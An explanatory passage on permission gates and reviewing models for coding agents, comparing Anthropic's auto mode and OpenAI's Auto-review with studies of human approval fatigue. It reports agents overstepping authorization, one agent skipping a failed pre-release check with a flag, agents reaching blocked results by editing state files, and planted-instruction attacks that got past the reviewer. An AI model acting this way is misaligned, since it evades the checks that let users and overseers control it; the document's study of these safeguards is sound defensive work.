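The revision also recommends, but does not require, that authorization systems issue short-lived tokens. Some servers present one fixed identity to an outside service on behalf of many client programs. Under the revision, these servers must get the user's consent separately for each newly registered client, since consent to one client shouldn't give another access to the user's account.

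These rules leave gaps. Binding a token to one server works fully only if the authorization system supports it. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from the previous revision, excludes servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output. In September 2026, WorkOS described the July revision as current and reported that many implementations still omitted the rules on naming the server and checking the token. WorkOS gave no count, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells login software. Even a correct token establishes only that the agent may use the server, so the programmer's agent could still open a ticket that reveals customer data.

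### NIST's tenets for agent identity

In February 2026, NIST began a project on agent identity with a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), which drew more than 600 responses. In October it published ten principles in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under these principles agents should have their own identities, traceable to whoever launched them, and their access should be minimal, temporary and revocable.

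According to the tenets, no single measure can solve the confused deputy problem. Preventing it requires explicit delegation from the user, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions, so that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same result. Vuppala's design follows this approach, since the application refuses the agent's attempt to grant access regardless of what prompted it.

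NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations with commercial products and a practice guide with example systems. Products that let a reviewing model approve an agent's requests will have difficulty meeting the demand for deterministic decisions, because the model may give different answers to the same request.

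## Approval by people and by reviewing models

When no rule settles a call, a person or a second model has to decide. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the person decides, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%.

### What a high approval rate can mean

Neither figure measures how carefully people read, because harmful calls are so rare that catching every one barely changes the approval rate. In the invented week of 1,000 calls used earlier, 980 were legitimate, so a reviewer who read every call and made no mistakes would approve 98% of them, while one who clicked "approve" without looking would approve 100%.

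Anthropic thinks many users have stopped reading permission requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Its evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is weak evidence, since a user may reject a plan because she wants the work done another way, and few people have a reason to reject a routine command such as `npm test`.

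A better test is to show people a dangerous command and count how many refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its reviewing model. Its published counts give this breakdown:

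| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

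The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so a programmer whose production database is at risk may well read more carefully. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change it wanted to make to its product. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout, but the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

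*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people from outside the software industry, who did less badly. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to review every action approved 40% of those seven on average. For another 44 participants, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven to them, and they approved 46% on average.

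Yan's participants were probably reading the prompts, because their answers varied with the action. In the group that approved everything by hand, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts the airport call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people would welcome it. The sessions were short and each prompt described the action in plain language, which prompts for shell commands often don't do.

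People were ignoring software prompts long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes three earlier studies. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when they resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. Akhawe and Felt reported in 2013 that the effectiveness of software warnings depends strongly on their design, which suggests that better prompts could help agents' users too.

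### How users escape the prompts

Many users turn off frequent approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from a period when the program asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving each step and instead watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but most of the interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. An interruption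 also comes after the agent has begun to act, which may be too late to stop it from deleting a database. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

Users can also avoid approval prompts by writing allow rules. Anthropic's August post reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line program had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter such as Python, the kind of rule that Trębacz and colleagues found inside OpenAI. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, which has almost no checks.

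Poor review of an agent's actions sometimes leads to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with users' review of actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and some users accepted that risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. The reports don't record how often agents worked without prompts and did no harm, so they can't show how risky it is to turn prompts off.

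*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, and concluded that the commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and a reviewing model they have little or no control over. A harness could instead learn from the user's earlier answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against this because users may repeatedly approve actions when they are tired or facing a deadline. A harness that treated each approval as a preference would then turn the user's least careful decisions into lasting rules.

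### What an approval should state

Most approval prompts for shell commands show the raw command on one line. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this gives the user less information than any other common form of approval, including previews of file edits and summaries of plans. A short command can be as hard to judge as a long one. For example, `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what code the file contains.

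The user needs to know what will change, where, and whether she can reverse it. For the programmer's branch, the prompt could say that the agent will send one commit to "fix-login" on the team's server, where colleagues can see it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. That would help her save her attention for the few actions she can't undo.

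An approval should also apply only to the action that the person saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. Vivek Vuppala's design in Biometric Update, described earlier, guards against this by relying on a record of what Emily saw when she confirmed her request for dashboard access, regardless of what the agent says later.

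Vuppala adds that the confirmation must come from a person. If the agent can click its own approve button, the record doesn't show that a person approved. He considers an ordinary login sufficient for routine requests. For riskier ones, he wants something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device). This matters most for agents that operate a browser, because they can click an approve button on a web page.

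### How long an approval should last

The programmer may want her approval to cover one command, the rest of the session or all future sessions. For actions that would otherwise break the sandbox's rules, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests security, accepts only approval for a single command, and NVIDIA's guidance states that "allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control."

NVIDIA's example is `.zshrc`, a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. Suppose a programmer lets the agent edit this file to add a harmless shortcut, and the harness stores her approval. Later the agent follows instructions planted in a web page and adds a malicious command to the same file. The harness applies her earlier approval without prompting her, so she never sees the second edit. NVIDIA therefore recommends that a harness never store approvals of this kind.

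The obvious drawback is more prompts, and NVIDIA warns in its own guidance that people get used to prompts and stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that a gate can become less safe when it sends her more calls. This result comes from a calculation using scored actions rather than an experiment with people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

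NVIDIA's approach is to keep prompts rare by using a sandbox and allowlists. Without either, a team that stopped storing approvals would get many prompts, and its programmers would probably approve most of them without reading them.

Even an approval for one action can become outdated. In Vuppala's design, Emily's confirmation expires if the agent doesn't use it. The system also checks that she is still eligible just before it grants access. If she has moved to another customer's account since she made the request, the system stops it for review.

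People can also decide in advance, but Yan's study suggests that they avoid it. A third group of 35 participants wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When later prompted under those rules, participants approved 67% of the overreach actions, compared with 40% in the group that had approved everything by hand.

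Part of this gap may come from selection, because participants who chose "never" didn't see the prompts and so couldn't refuse them. Selection explains little of the gap for spending and for sending information, where 31 of the 35 chose "ask". Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. The finding is therefore tentative, but it doesn't support the idea that people become stricter when they write their own rules.

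### How auto mode reviews a call

Anthropic built auto mode for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off. It sorts each call into one of three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and the user's own rules.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run immediately. So do calls that match the user's narrow allow rules.
2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These run without review because the user can inspect them later through version control.
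3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, outside services, new subagents and changes to files elsewhere go to the reviewing model.

The reviewing model then works in two stages. In the first, it outputs yes or no as a single token (roughly a word), with instructions to block when in doubt. The call runs if the model allows it; otherwise, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

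The model is instructed to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model has to assess the script. It must also treat anything the agent chose on its own initiative as unauthorized. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them. More than twenty block rules, with a short list of exceptions, cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security settings and skipping review on shared systems.

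The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes tool results because web pages and files may contain planted instructions. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the project's passwords to a website, the reviewer doesn't receive the file, but it can compare the agent's attempt to send them with what the user requested.

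Without tool results, the reviewer can't always tell where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic still withholds tool results, and has some evidence for this choice. The reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it saw the agent's prose and the tool results. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages as well as the prose and tool results, the reviewer missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

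Two further checks cover gaps in this design. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if one seems to contain planted instructions. The reviewer also checks tasks when one agent hands them to a subagent, because the subagent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so an unauthorized task would look authorized. The reviewer then reviews the subagent's actions again before the results go back to the first agent.

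Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context. According to the August post, the reviewer now checks whether a `git push` would go to a public or private repository, and whether the user has uncommitted work that a command could discard.

### What 52 cases can show

The error rates given earlier for the original version come from 10,000 ordinary calls and 52 overeager actions. The overeager actions came from real sessions, where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards. Anthropic also tested 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company.

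| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Missed, 52 real overeager actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the first has flagged. On the ordinary calls, it released about 810 of roughly 850 false alarms, which makes the system usable. It also released some calls that the first stage had correctly flagged, including 39 of the synthetic attempts. Anthropic chose to miss more harmful actions in exchange for far fewer false blocks.

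The wide interval around the 17% comes from Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fits a small sample:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The same calculation for the 1,000 synthetic attempts gives a much narrower interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, but Anthropic generated those cases.

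The interval accounts only for chance. The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions adds another uncertainty, because the set includes only overeager actions that somebody noticed. The reviewer may do better or worse on those that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force push, or treated earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change that helped with this problem did more harm than good overall.

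### How Auto-review differs

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex already confines commands to a sandbox, and Auto-review handles the agent's escalation requests, which would otherwise go to the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, it also reviews blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, some calls to outside tools and visits to new websites. It does not review actions that the sandbox permits. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer, and it approved 713.

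The reviewer is a second Codex agent with a narrower job. Trębacz and colleagues wanted a separate model to decide on approvals because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the tool calls and their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only checks, though it rarely does.

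OpenAI thus shows its reviewer tool results and the agent's account of why an action is fine, both of which Anthropic removes. The reviewer can use tool results to confirm that "job abc123" belongs to the user, but planted instructions in those results, or the agent's account, could mislead it. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same model and cases, so it isn't clear which is better overall.

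A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry in the same context. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which receives the user's approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This is close to NVIDIA's rule, since the approval doesn't extend to similar actions later.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real escalation requests from March 2026 that users had also approved. The other 0.9% are disagreements with users, and some of those refusals may have been correct. On synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When destructive deletions and data tampering are included, the refusal rate falls to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed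 most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed.

### Why the two sets of figures don't compare

Auto-review's 90.3% is not directly comparable with the 83% of overeager actions that auto mode caught, because the 90.3% comes from invented cases and the 83% from real sessions. Auto mode did much better on invented cases, where it caught 94.3%. Even if the cases were alike, the interval for auto mode's 83% runs from about 70% to 91%, which includes OpenAI's figure.

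| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it reviews | Most shell commands and outside services | Requests to leave the sandbox, and others that need approval |
| Text it sees | User's messages and tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and tool results |
| Ordinary calls refused | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of a sample of real escalation requests |
| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real ones | 90.3% of synthetic ones |

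The refusal rates also have different denominators. Auto-review receives only the calls that the sandbox has stopped, which are more likely to be unusual than a typical shell command. When Trębacz and colleagues count every action, including those inside the sandbox, the share that goes ahead rises to 99.93%. By that measure Codex refuses far less than Claude Code, but this assumes that everything inside the sandbox is acceptable, and an agent can still delete the programmer's uncommitted work there without any review.

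### Later and independent tests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open which resources the agent could touch or how much it could change. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authorization (95% interval 74% to 87%).

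Some of this came from the second tier, because over a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which the reviewer never saw. When the usual command for a cleanup task wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions that did reach it, and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests that were hard to judge. The results do show that the average for ordinary work isn't reliable when instructions are vague.

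Code already in the repository causes a different problem. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a command meant to remove old build files and rebuild a program. Depending on the instructions in the project's Makefile, it may delete only those files or delete the source code. Auto mode's reviewer can assess a script that the agent writes, because the script is part of a tool call. An existing script reaches the agent as a tool result, which the reviewer doesn't see.

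Wu and colleagues measured how often tasks on two benchmarks ended in harm. SABER contains 682 programming tasks, each with a specific danger. In 102 tasks from their own benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, the harm is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, reports the effects to a reviewing model, and restores the earlier state if the model refuses. They also ran Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in reviewer.

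| | SABER | YoloFS-Ext |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code with Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because they share a harness, an agent and a reviewing model. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer in both, so they tested the design of auto mode without Anthropic's own model. They also ran a version of Caper's reviewer that read the full conversation but got no report of each command's effects. It blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones, compared with 1.0% when Caper had the report. The report made the reviewer both safer and less obstructive.

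This approach only works for actions that the system can undo. Wu and colleagues disabled the network during the trial run because nobody can take back data once it has left. A tool might also behave differently in a later run, or detect the trial and wait until it ends to cause harm. The researchers left out Codex because its default sandbox would let most of the harmful actions run without sending them to Auto-review.

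Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against planted instructions, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result is little evidence of how well auto mode itself works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review had more attacks to stop. The test left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

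A zero on a fixed set of scenarios doesn't rule out other attacks. On 26 August 2026, the researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. Two variants worked in three and four of five runs. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that each step looked reasonable by itself and that Rehberger's method wasn't among the 72 scenarios. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, as Rehberger acknowledges, but they show that such attacks exist.

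Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic for two weeks, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% average includes attacks Anthropic had seen. On a separate set Anthropic never saw, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

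Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The figures cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures are consistent with the result from the paid testers but can't confirm it.

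### Where a person should still decide

Neither company claims that its reviewer is fully reliable. Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teamers found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving a command, and they don't expect such systems to become deterministic. They also warn that Auto-review can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

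Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission checks, but it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. In August, Anthropic made it the default on several paid plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from version 2.1.283 interactive sessions start in it on every plan. In the announcement, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

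That advice is hard to reconcile with testers catching 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless the review is of a different kind. A programmer who sees two requests a day, each with a clear account of what will change, has a much better chance of noticing a mistake than one who has just answered fifty. A reviewing model can handle the routine calls. The programmer can then use an ask rule, which also applies in auto mode, to require her own approval for a few actions, such as a production deployment.

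Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that a reviewing model is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study still got through. Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of language models, wants more independent tests of the claims about planted instructions. Until then, he prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm, so that a wrong approval does little damage.

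## When a refusal should stop the agent

Suppose the coding agent has fixed the failing test and tries to open a ticket, but the reviewing model refuses the call because the text contains internal file paths. The harness can stop the agent and wait for the programmer, but if she is at lunch, nothing else gets done. It can return the refusal to the agent, which may find a safer route, such as a ticket without the paths. It can save the question for her and let the agent do other work. Or it can end the run, which protects the issue tracker but abandons the remaining work. The harness has the same options when the gate is unsure about a call.

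An agent can resolve some refusals without interrupting the programmer. For example, auto mode's reviewer blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the folder's name is in a variable whose value the reviewer doesn't have. According to Anthropic, the agent can clear this block by rerunning the command with the actual path written out.

Other retries are attempts to get around a check. In one entry from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment command failed a pre-release check, and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped it. OpenAI tries to prevent this by instructing Codex, with each refusal, not to seek the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. Codex is told to continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise to stop and ask the user. Agents don't follow every instruction, as the experiments with AGENTS.md files showed, so the harness also needs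 to enforce a limit itself.

An agent that looks for a safer route after a refusal often finds one. Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which the reviewer refused seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Seven cases are very few, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that across OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

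Deferring a question works only if the remaining work doesn't depend on the answer. The ticket can wait until the programmer returns, but if the gate blocks installation of the missing library, the agent can't run the tests. The agent's loop also needs a result for each call before the model can continue. The simplest way to queue a question is therefore to refuse the call now and let the user approve a retry later. Claude Code lists refused actions under "Recently blocked", and Codex keeps up to ten recent refusals for each conversation. In both, the user can select a refused action and approve it.

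### Deferred interruption

Deferred interruption is a rule under which a refusal doesn't stop the agent at once, and the harness calls a person only when a stated condition is met. A complete rule has three parts:

- what the agent may do in the meantime
- what triggers the call to a person
- what happens if nobody answers

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can continue after a refusal, doing anything the gate permits. After a set number of refusals, the harness shows the user a prompt. The behavior when no user is present has changed since Anthropic released auto mode, and the change affects how safe the arrangement is.

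Anthropic chose deferred interruption because false blocks would otherwise disrupt long tasks. Its reviewer wrongly refused only 0.4% of ordinary calls, but in a task with 300 legitimate calls, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996³⁰⁰, or about 70%, if the errors are independent. A harness that stopped at every refusal would interrupt most such tasks unnecessarily. With deferred interruption, the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block.

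The agent can also be unsure what the user wants before the gate refuses anything. Auto mode nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, though the agent still asks when the user's prompt relies on it doing so. This saves the user time, but it leaves more uncertain choices to the agent and makes the gate more important.

### Quit signals and restartable calls

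Time-sharing systems had to solve a similar problem, because users needed to stop a program without losing everything it had done. A CTSS user did this with a quit signal. On one model of Teletype, she pressed and released the break key, and the supervisor stopped her program even if it was typing out results.

Corbató and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stopped program, "dormant" and "dead". The supervisor kept a dormant program's memory contents and machine state, so the user could inspect, change or restart it. It discarded both when a program was dead. A quit signal made the program dormant, so the user could change her mind.

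The quit signal also had levels. A program such as a debugger could tell the supervisor where to return control when the user quit. The first signal then stopped whatever the debugger was running and returned the user to the debugger, and a second took her out of the debugger as well. A harness could likewise distinguish between stopping one command and stopping the whole agent.

CTSS preserved the state of a program's memory, but that is enough only if the program stops at a sensible point. Another MIT system, the Incompatible Time Sharing system (ITS), written at the university's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the late 1960s, had a stricter rule. Bawden explains it in *PCLSRing*, the paper named after the rule: no program may ever observe another in the middle of a system call, which is a request to the operating system, for example to delete a file. To other programs, the call has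 either happened or not happened.

When one program needed to interrupt another, ITS handled it according to what the other was doing:

- If it was running its own code, ITS could stop it immediately.
- If it was inside a system call and waiting for something, ITS cleaned up and moved it back to the start of the call, so that it would make the call again when it resumed.
- If it was inside a system call and making progress, ITS set a flag and let it go on until it either finished the call or had to wait.

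The program that requested the interruption therefore might have to wait for it. In return, it could always determine what had happened. If a user interrupted a program that was deleting a file, the program's position in its code showed whether the file had been deleted.

Some calls could be neither undone nor finished quickly. Suppose a program was interrupted after printing 300 of 1,000 characters on a slow terminal. ITS changed the program's own record of the request to cover only the remaining 700, starting at the 301st. When the program resumed, it repeated the call and printed the rest. Bawden writes that no other operating system adopted the rule, although he thought it too useful to neglect.

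### Stopping halfway through a deployment

One advantage of a permission gate over ITS is that it acts before a call begins, so it never stops an agent partway through that call. But many operations that must be completed in full take several calls, and the gate may stop the agent between them.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to release a new version of a shop's website, which runs on four servers. The agent updates two of them. The reviewing model then refuses three attempts to update the third, and the harness stops the agent. No call was interrupted partway, but two servers now run the new version and two run the old one. Customers may see different prices depending on which server answers them. The shop is worse off than if the agent had finished the release or never started it.

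The lesson from ITS is to treat the whole release as one operation that either completes or restarts. The programmer could give the agent one deployment tool instead of separate commands for each server. The gate would then allow or refuse the release before any server had changed. The tool would record which servers it had updated, much as ITS updated the character count, so a second run would start with the third server.

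An operator who has an agent update a production system should decide beforehand how to undo the update. Restoring the old version also changes the system, so a reviewing model may refuse it for the same reason it refused the update. If the operator allows that one command in advance, the gate won't block the step that would make it safe to stop.

Neither measure helps with irreversible steps. If the release includes an email to all customers, the tool should send it last and record that it has done so, or a restart may send it twice. With a single deployment tool, one approval also authorizes more actions, so the approver needs to know everything the tool will do. This is a reason to reserve such tools for operations that are dangerous to leave half done.

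### The counters in Claude Code and Codex

Both products trigger an interruption by counting refusals. They agree on three in a row, but their wider counts work differently.

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Wider count | 20 in the session | 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Period covered | The session | One turn |
| At the limit | Prompts the user | Warns the user and ends the turn |
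| If nobody is there | Refuses the call and continues | The turn still ends |

In Claude Code, approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. The total count of refusals lasts for the session and resets only when it reaches 20 and triggers a prompt. Users can't change either threshold. In Codex, any review that doesn't end in a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals. OpenAI says these numbers are from its current open-source code, so later versions may use different ones.

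Claude Code's rule for runs without a user has changed. When Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the week of 23 March 2026, a run started with the `-p` option, which people use to run Claude Code from scripts, ended when it reached either threshold. *Claude Code Digest* (2026), a summary of changes to the documentation from 24 March, concluded that users could no longer leave such a run going overnight and assume it would eventually find the right command. According to Anthropic's current documentation, if the run has no way to ask a person, Claude Code blocks the refused action but lets the agent keep working.

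The current rule is better for a job with many independent parts, because one badly understood service no longer ends the whole night's work. It is worse when the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, because the thresholds no longer limit how often it can try.

### How often false blocks reach the limit

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the average number of legitimate calls before the twentieth false block is

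20 ÷ 0.004 = 5,000.

A session with 1,000 legitimate calls would have about four false blocks and would almost certainly not reach 20. A session that runs for days might reach 20 even though the agent has done nothing wrong, but one unnecessary prompt about every 5,000 calls would be little burden on the programmer.

Three false blocks in a row would be nearly impossible if each error were independent of the others. The probability for any three particular calls is 0.004³, or about one in 15.6 million. The average wait for such a run is

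(1 ÷ 0.004³ − 1) ÷ (1 − 0.004) ≈ 15.7 million calls.

If errors were independent, three mistaken refusals in a row would occur about once every 60 years at 5,000 calls a week. Three refusals in a row would then be strong evidence that the agent was attempting something harmful.

Successive refusals are not independent, because the agent's next request usually serves the same purpose as the one just refused. Suppose the agent has to upload test results to a storage service that the company owns, but the reviewing model's context doesn't include that fact. The reviewer classifies the upload as a leak and refuses it. When the agent tries another command for the same upload, the reviewer refuses again for the same reason. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer is missing context about the user's infrastructure, and advises administrators to add trusted services to the reviewer's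 settings.

Even a modest link between errors can cut the expected time before false blocks reach the limit of three from decades to days. Suppose the overall false-block rate stays at 0.4%, but half of all false blocks lead straight to another. False blocks then come in chains with an average length of two, so a new chain begins on 0.2% of calls. A quarter of the chains reach three blocks, so the agent hits the limit of three about once in 2,000 calls, well before the limit of 20. The figure of one half is invented, and nobody has published the real one.

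The same reasoning applies to Codex's wider count of ten refusals in 50 reviews. That is a refusal rate of 20%, compared with about 1% for the reviewer in OpenAI's snapshot. If refusals occurred at random at that 1% rate, the chance of ten in a given set of 50 reviews would be about one in 14 billion. Only clusters of refusals therefore trigger Codex's two limits. Refusals spread thinly over a long session can also trigger Claude Code's count of 20, which makes it better at detecting an agent that returns to a forbidden action every few hours.

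Several refusals close together are worth the user's attention, whether the agent or the reviewer is at fault. If the agent keeps trying to do something she wouldn't want, she can stop it. If the reviewer doesn't know that a storage service belongs to the company, she can tell it so, which the agent can't do on its own authority.

However, neither company's rule accounts for how serious a refused action was. Three refused uploads of test results count the same as three attempts to send out passwords. Even one attempt to send out passwords probably justifies calling someone at once, and a harness could easily have a short list of refusals that trigger a call.

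### Pausing one call when nobody is watching

An agent is easy to suspend. The harness sends the model the whole conversation each time, so it can resume the agent later from the saved conversation, the pending call and the call's identifier. In CTSS terms, the agent becomes dormant. The CTSS supervisor treated a program waiting for a line of typing in much the same way, setting it aside to run other people's programs and returning to it when the line arrived.

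In an unattended run, someone has to provide a way to ask the question. Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude Code can do this with the callback described earlier, which could send the call to an engineer on duty and return her answer. Her decision applies only to that call, and the agent keeps its other permissions. The `-p` option similarly accepts a tool that answers permission prompts.

If the developer supplies none of these, Claude Code refuses the calls that need approval. It also has an option for applications that should never show prompts, which skips the callback, lets a hook make a final decision, and refuses the call if the hook makes none. In both cases, Claude Code refuses only that call, and the agent can still do whatever its rules allow.

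A nightly job that waits until morning for a person to answer about one ticket may hold up everything after it. A developer can set a deadline, after which the callback refuses the call and the agent moves on. She should not have the callback approve the call instead, because an engineer who is asleep hasn't consented to it.

The reviewing model may also fail to answer. Codex refuses a call when its review times out, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), an article on Codex's reviewer. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The agent should look for a safer action after a refusal, but the original action may still be acceptable after a timeout.

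Claude Code also denies an action when Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it, and it can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row. It doesn't count a denial towards the limits of 3 and 20 when a separate safety check has refused the reviewer's own request. This exception is sensible, because a fault in the reviewing service could otherwise be mistaken for an agent that keeps attempting denied actions.

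### Overrides and approvals that go stale

A person called in after a refusal may decide that the gate was wrong. In Codex, they can allow the single retry described earlier by typing `/approve` and selecting the action from the list of recent refusals. Codex then adds a marker with developer authority to the conversation to notify the reviewer of the override. The agent can't get the same effect by claiming that the user agreed.

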